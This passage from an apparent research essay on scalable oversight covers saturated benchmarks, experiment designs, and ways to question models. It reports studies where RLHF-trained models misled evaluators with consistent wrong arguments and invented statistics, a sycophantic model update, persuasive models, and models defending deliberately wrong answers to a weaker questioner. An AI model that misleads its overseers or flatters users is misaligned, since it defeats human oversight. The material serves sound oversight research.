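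That test is GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Its authors include Samuel Bowman, who led the chat experiment, and Julian Michael, who led the first study of assigned consultancy. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. The questions were meant to be "Google-proof", so that a clever person with a search engine but no training in the subject would still get them wrong.

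Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions in GPQA. According to Vals AI, a company that tests models, a question qualified for this set if the experts who checked it answered correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts who could search the web. Those figures probably describe a larger set of GPQA questions, since a question was included in Diamond only if the experts who checked it got it right.

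In September 2026, OpenAI announced its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that it scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The five other models in the announcement's table, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. Artificial Analysis ran the test independently and got 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI now lists the benchmark as archived.

A score of 96% leaves about eight wrong answers. Even if a hundred people questioned the model about each one, the result would depend on the peculiarities of those eight questions, and the answer key may be wrong on some of them. The accuracy of people working with the model would also be almost useless as a measure of how well they had overseen it, because someone who agreed with everything it said would score 96%.

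Deferring to the model selectively would hardly change that. Someone who answers 34% of the questions correctly without help could expect to correct about one of the 198 answers, if the model's mistakes are unrelated to what she knows.

MMLU and QuALITY are easier than GPQA, so they are even less likely to be useful tests of current models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of retrieving details from inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels. That test doesn't measure whether a model understands a story, but stories as short as those in QuALITY are no longer much of an obstacle.

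Researchers can still find tests on which leading models make many mistakes. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the highest score in OpenAI's table is 65.0%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 using tools. That leaves hundreds of wrong answers for people to catch. But the questions cover so many specialised subjects that non-experts will often not understand them, and some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from the test posted online. A new test may also not stay hard for long. In the same table, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

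### Making the gap without a harder test

If researchers repeat the experiment with a better model and the same questions, the model's mistakes disappear. They can keep its error rate the same by finding harder questions, but if people then do worse, they can't tell whether that is because the model has become more convincing or because the subject has become harder. Researchers have several ways around this, but each keeps something fixed that will change in real use.

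Researchers can withhold information from the judge, as in the QuALITY debates, where the judge couldn't read the story. This works with a model of any strength, because it weakens the judge instead of improving the model. It's a good test of whether the judge can learn the truth from a model that has read something the judge hasn't. Real overseers will often be in that position, for example when a model has read ten thousand pages of company records.

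Withholding information from the judge is a poor test of whether people can follow reasoning that is beyond them. Kenton and colleagues call this restriction artificial and argue that future models will differ from people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge, not only in access to information. Two of their tasks nearly separate the information gap from the reasoning gap. Both use GPQA questions, but in one the debaters also have an article that explains the answer and can quote it to the judge. If a method helps only in that version, it is giving the judge information but doing little to improve the judge's reasoning.

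Even when the story is hidden from judges, a leading model that has it will answer nearly every question correctly. Researchers therefore have to assign the model wrong answers, which judges may find easier to reject than mistakes it makes on its own.

Using weak models as judges allows experiments at a scale no study with people could match. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls, covering nine tasks with 128 questions each. Researchers can also control the gap in ability between the judge and the model it oversees more finely than they can with human judges. They can change the gap in small steps while keeping the questions the same, or change the questions while keeping the gap the same. If a method fails with every weak judge, or if its benefit shrinks steadily as the gap grows, that is a useful warning before anyone pays for a study with people.

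Whether a success would carry over to people is much less certain. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate but made a small model worse than chance. A weak model has also learned from much the same text as a strong one, so it may share the strong model's misconceptions and know little that the strong model doesn't. People bring different experience, but they also get tired and bored, and they prefer some conclusions to others. Model judges are probably most useful for finding out which comparisons are worth running with people.

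Researchers can still study genuine mistakes by using older models. Recchia and colleagues published their experiments in 2025 but used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they could choose questions that the model got right 75% of the time. They didn't have to tell the model to lie, and experts could check the answers with confidence. Using older models is the easiest way to study the chat baseline with human judges today, and it can show whether people recognise genuine mistakes on subjects they know little about.

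But an old model's errors may be easier to notice than those of its successors. In that chat experiment, many of the people who corrected GPT-3.5 did so after it had contradicted itself. A newer model that is wrong just as often, on harder questions, may contradict itself less. One could test this by giving the same group of people an old model and a new one, each with questions that it gets right 75% of the time, along with a third set of questions that both models get wrong. The first two sets would show how people do when the questions get harder but the share of errors stays the same. The third would show whether the newer model misleads people more easily on the same questions. The third set may be small, and its questions would be unusual, because newer models can correctly answer most of the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

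### Open-ended work

Sandwiching was meant for open-ended work, but all of these designs can use multiple-choice questions, and most have. An overseer given four options knows that one of them is right, a guarantee she wouldn't have with a treatment plan or a legal memo.

The 2024 meta-analysis has some weakly encouraging evidence on open-ended tasks. When people had to choose from a set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.27). When people had to create something, such as text or an image, combinations did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two figures is unlikely to be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person having the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In the 2026 synthesis, combinations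 also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments.

Another explanation is that people and AI were more evenly matched on creative tasks. The 2026 synthesis found that AI clearly outperformed people on decisions, while the two did about equally well at creating things. If combinations do worse mainly when the AI is stronger, they may also do worse on creative tasks once AI is better at those. Producing a good text with a model is also different from overseeing the model, because a person can improve the style and structure of a medical leaflet and still miss a sentence that would harm a patient.

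Experts have to read the leaflet to find out whether she'd catch that sentence. They could also assess a version the model wrote alone and one written under expert supervision, which would provide the upper bound that the 2022 experiment lacked. Only this design can reveal important omissions, since multiple-choice questions don't test for what an answer left out. It's also slow and expensive, and experts disagree.

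Experts can do some of the marking work in advance. HealthBench Professional is a set of 525 conversations with clinicians, for which doctors have written marking criteria. The best score in OpenAI's table is 63.4%, so people still have room to improve on the model. Non-clinicians could work on these tasks with a model, and the same criteria would show whether their answers were better than the model's own. However, a model, GPT-5.4, does the marking. If it overlooks the same things as the model that helped write the answer, the score will be too high, so doctors would still have to check a sample.

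Expert assessment also becomes harder when models outperform the experts, but it can still be useful at first, because people can often check work that they couldn't have produced. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240, and it published the proof along with material for verifying it. Mathematicians who had failed to find the proof can still check it line by line. To test oversight on problems at the edge of what experts can do, researchers could ask people with less training to question a model about several proofs, some of them flawed, and compare their verdicts with the mathematicians'. Doctors can't check medical advice line by line in this way, and when a doctor disagrees with a model that is usually better than she is, her disagreement is no longer enough to tell which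 of them is wrong.

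## Can questioning expose a model that is consistently wrong or trained to convince?

Someone who can't check an answer can still ask about it in several ways and see whether the replies are consistent. True statements never conflict, so a contradiction shows that at least one reply is false, and a model that invents a new answer each time will soon contradict itself. In Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, many of the people who corrected GPT-3.5 did so after getting it to contradict itself. The method fails when the false replies are consistent with one another.

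### What repeated questions can catch

Suppose a model is given 100 questions with four options each. It always answers 70 correctly, picks an option at random each time on another 20, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the remaining 10. A user asks every question several times, each time in a new conversation, and keeps only the answers that never change.

| Times asked | Questions with matching answers | Share of those answers that are right |
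|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 85 | 83.8% |
| 3 | 81 | 86.5% |
| 10 | 80 | 87.5% |

Asking a second time removes most of the guesses. Further repetition helps little, because it doesn't remove the ten learned errors. A user who grows more confident each time will end up most confident in these errors, much like the participant who asked about Lewin's leadership study.

Asking related questions is a better way to expose a consistent error than repeating the same question. If a model gives the wrong date for a law but the right dates for court cases decided under it, a user who asks about both may find a case older than the law. But this only works if the model is right about the cases. If it learned a set of mistaken facts from the same source, they may all be consistent with each other.

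Police question suspects separately so that they can't agree on a story. Questioning a model in separate conversations is a weaker check, because the same trained model produces the replies in both. A deceptive model doesn't need to remember its earlier lie if it would produce the same one again.

A contradiction isn't proof of an error either. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites several studies in which models changed their position when users argued with them. If a user says "Are you sure? I thought it was B" and the model switches to B, she may have learned only that it changes its answer easily when challenged. She'd learn more by asking in separate conversations, without revealing which answer she suspects.

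### Training on approval

Training can also remove the contradictions that expose a model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two models of seven billion parameters each, which was small even then. One answered QuALITY reading questions, reduced to two options each, and argued for its choices. The other wrote Python programs.

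The researchers trained both models with reinforcement learning on rewards meant to approximate human approval. For the reading questions, they tried a general reward model, based on people's votes between chatbot answers, and a task-specific one, based on people's judgments of arguments about such questions. For the programming problems, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

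People then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes to read the model's argument and check it against the story. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
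| Change in outputs people approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, but the models were barely more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, reports that accuracy on the reading questions fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers became more convincing.

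The evaluators hadn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

Before training, the reading model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, it argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented better evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up figures, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

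The results of this study show that training can unintentionally remove contradictions from a model's arguments, and contradictions are one of the signs a questioner looks for. The results don't show that cross-examination would have failed, because nobody in the study could question the model. A model can make an argument free of contradictions and still say something different in a new conversation.

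### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training setup produced much of this effect. During training, the code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), to their first few hundred. They estimate that this made 86 to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good.

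When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

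They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The programming experiment had a similar but milder problem, since the code cut off about a third of the prompts. In the forum version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this problem explained most of the result.

In a reply included in the same post, Wen's team argues that cutting long texts is common in widely used training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The team still says the deception was unintended, but accepts that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

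Both sides' experiments leave out the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the model can find the right answer but whoever rewards it can't check. Neither the model nor the reward model had enough of the story in the original experiment, and both had all of it in the corrected one. Giving the full story only to the model would show whether it learns to answer correctly or just to sound correct when the reward model can't check its answers.

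The critique makes the original results poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models, but it doesn't undermine the finding that people were worse at judging these particular models after training. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say the problem has already appeared in products trained on users' reactions. Lambert gives an example from April 2025, when an updated GPT-4o responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. OpenAI later withdrew the update.

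### Persuasion and facts

Newer models can be very persuasive without any special training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Each model or person tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy in a text conversation. The models moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters by about 8.

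Models also raised more money than professional fundraisers. When participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a professional fundraiser.

These results provide little direct evidence about how well people judge facts. Policy positions can't be checked against a known correct answer, and someone who changes her mind about one, or gives money to a charity, hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Participants were asked for their opinions, whereas an overseer's job is to look for errors. The models' effect on opinion also mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

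Their findings about accuracy are more relevant to oversight. An automated fact-checker checked the factual claims in each conversation. The share of false claims barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes in opinion as accurate ones.

The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds in a typical-length conversation, which is too fast for anyone to check them. When the researchers limited models to the debaters' message length and typing speed, the models made only about 12 claims and became less persuasive, doing no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The study didn't test whether the limits also helped people spot false claims. An overseer could easily try slowing a model down by asking for one claim at a time.

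A developer could also train a model specifically to persuade. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

### When do checks justify accepting a claim?

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a user's checks would justify accepting a claim from a model that may say anything to convince her. It adapts the interactive proof from computer science, in which a powerful "prover" makes a claim and a "verifier" with limited resources tests it.

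Here, the model is the prover and the person is the verifier. The claim stays fixed, and in each round she asks for a detail and checks it. She accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first.

A false claim can pass a check in two ways. The check may miss the problem even when she carries it out correctly, which happens with probability *q* at most. Or she may carry it out wrongly, for example by misreading a date. If she does it correctly with probability *c* at least, and we assume that a false claim always passes when she makes a mistake, then:

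chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*)

Suppose she does 90% of checks correctly, and a check done correctly still misses a false claim 20% of the time. A false claim then passes one check at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, of the time. If that limit holds in every round, a false claim passes three checks at most 0.28³, or about 2.2%, of the time. The chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on how often the model makes false claims.

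More checks also increase the risk of rejecting a true claim, because any mistake she makes could cause a check to fail. If the model always supplies what she needs, she is guaranteed to accept a true claim at least 73% of the time (0.9³) after three checks, and at least 59% after five. These figures are lower if the model sometimes gives an unhelpful reply.

### When the checks share a weakness

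Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that multiplying 28% by itself doesn't require the checks to be independent. But the pass rate must be at most 28% in every round, not just on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds and even if the claim has already passed several checks.

The table shows two more invented cases of what can go wrong, in which false claims also pass the first check 28% of the time. In the first, a fifth of false claims are so consistent that they pass every check, and each of the others has a 10% chance of passing each time. In the second, one reviewer in ten misunderstands the subject and passes every false claim, while the rest understand it but still miss 20% of false claims.

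| Checks passed | Limit holds in every round | A fifth of false claims always pass | One reviewer in ten always passes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 20.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 20.1% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After three checks, the real risk is about nine times the calculated risk if some false claims always pass, and about five times if some reviewers always pass false claims. Further checks hardly help in either case. Asking a model the same question repeatedly falls under the first case. The user can't predict how often false answers will survive five repeats from the measured average for one, because the answers that survive the first repeat are the most likely to survive the rest.

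A reliable limit has to come from the task itself. In the paper's main example, an organiser checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, she lists everything that must be true of a valid schedule, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. She then picks items at random and checks them against the original records. The model can't change the list, the records or the random choice, however persuasive it is.

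Even so, random checks can be weak. If the list has 100 items and only one conflict, a single check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the organiser again carries out 90% of checks correctly, the false claim could pass 20 checks up to 83% of the time. She would need 332 checks to bring that below 5%, so it would be more sensible to go through the whole list once.

A better check finds most errors wherever they are. A user can test a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers) by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. This takes far less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication. A wrong product fails the test at least half the time, so five tests, carried out perfectly, would miss it at most about 3% of the time.

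The organiser can still ask follow-up questions when something looks suspicious. But the model's replies may influence what she asks next, so only the checks she chose at random count towards the guarantee.

### The same idea tested on models

Nobody has measured how reliably people would carry out such checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc had a model, rather than a person, question another model, and they did not include the random checks that the guarantee requires. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. This rose to 9.1% when the researchers also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence.

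Haiku did worse with Sonnet's own mistakes. When Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, its first answer was wrong on 47 questions, and Haiku accepted seven of those answers (15%) unchanged. Kenton and colleagues' judges had the same difficulty. The 47 questions were presumably harder than average, so the comparison doesn't show that honest errors are more convincing than lies.

On 513 multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's questioning didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Haiku accepted 25% of Sonnet's right first answers unchanged and 32% of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the same questions, it accepted 74% of the right first answers and 37% of the wrong ones, so questioning can help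 on hard problems if the questioner is capable enough.

### Which checks keep their value?

A check works against a convincing model if a false claim would probably fail it no matter what the model said. Searching the original text for a verbatim quotation is such a check, but it only catches invented quotations. The reading model in Wen's experiment also supported wrong answers with real fragments of the story. A user therefore needs to read the surrounding text and look for passages that support the other answer, without relying on the model to choose them.

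A user can redo a calculation without trusting the model, but she also has to check where the numbers came from. Running a program is a good test if the inputs aren't predictable. Wen and colleagues found that some wrong programs from the trained model passed every test their evaluators wrote, usually three to five. One of these programs passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. Unusual or randomly generated inputs would have been more likely to expose the fault.

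Outside sources help if their errors are independent of the model's. A textbook may repeat a mistake that the model learned, in which case the two will agree even though both are wrong. It's safer for the user to find and check the original study, court record or dataset herself. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out, confirming what a source says doesn't show that the source is right.

Other techniques depend on the model's candour. They include asking the model how sure it is, asking how it reached its answer, having it criticise that answer, and asking for the best case for each option. A model's explanation of how it reached its answer, for example, can leave out things that influenced it. These techniques can still expose careless mistakes by a model that is trying to help. They are also useful when the reply contains something the user can check herself. If a model says its program may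 fail on an empty list, she can run it on one.
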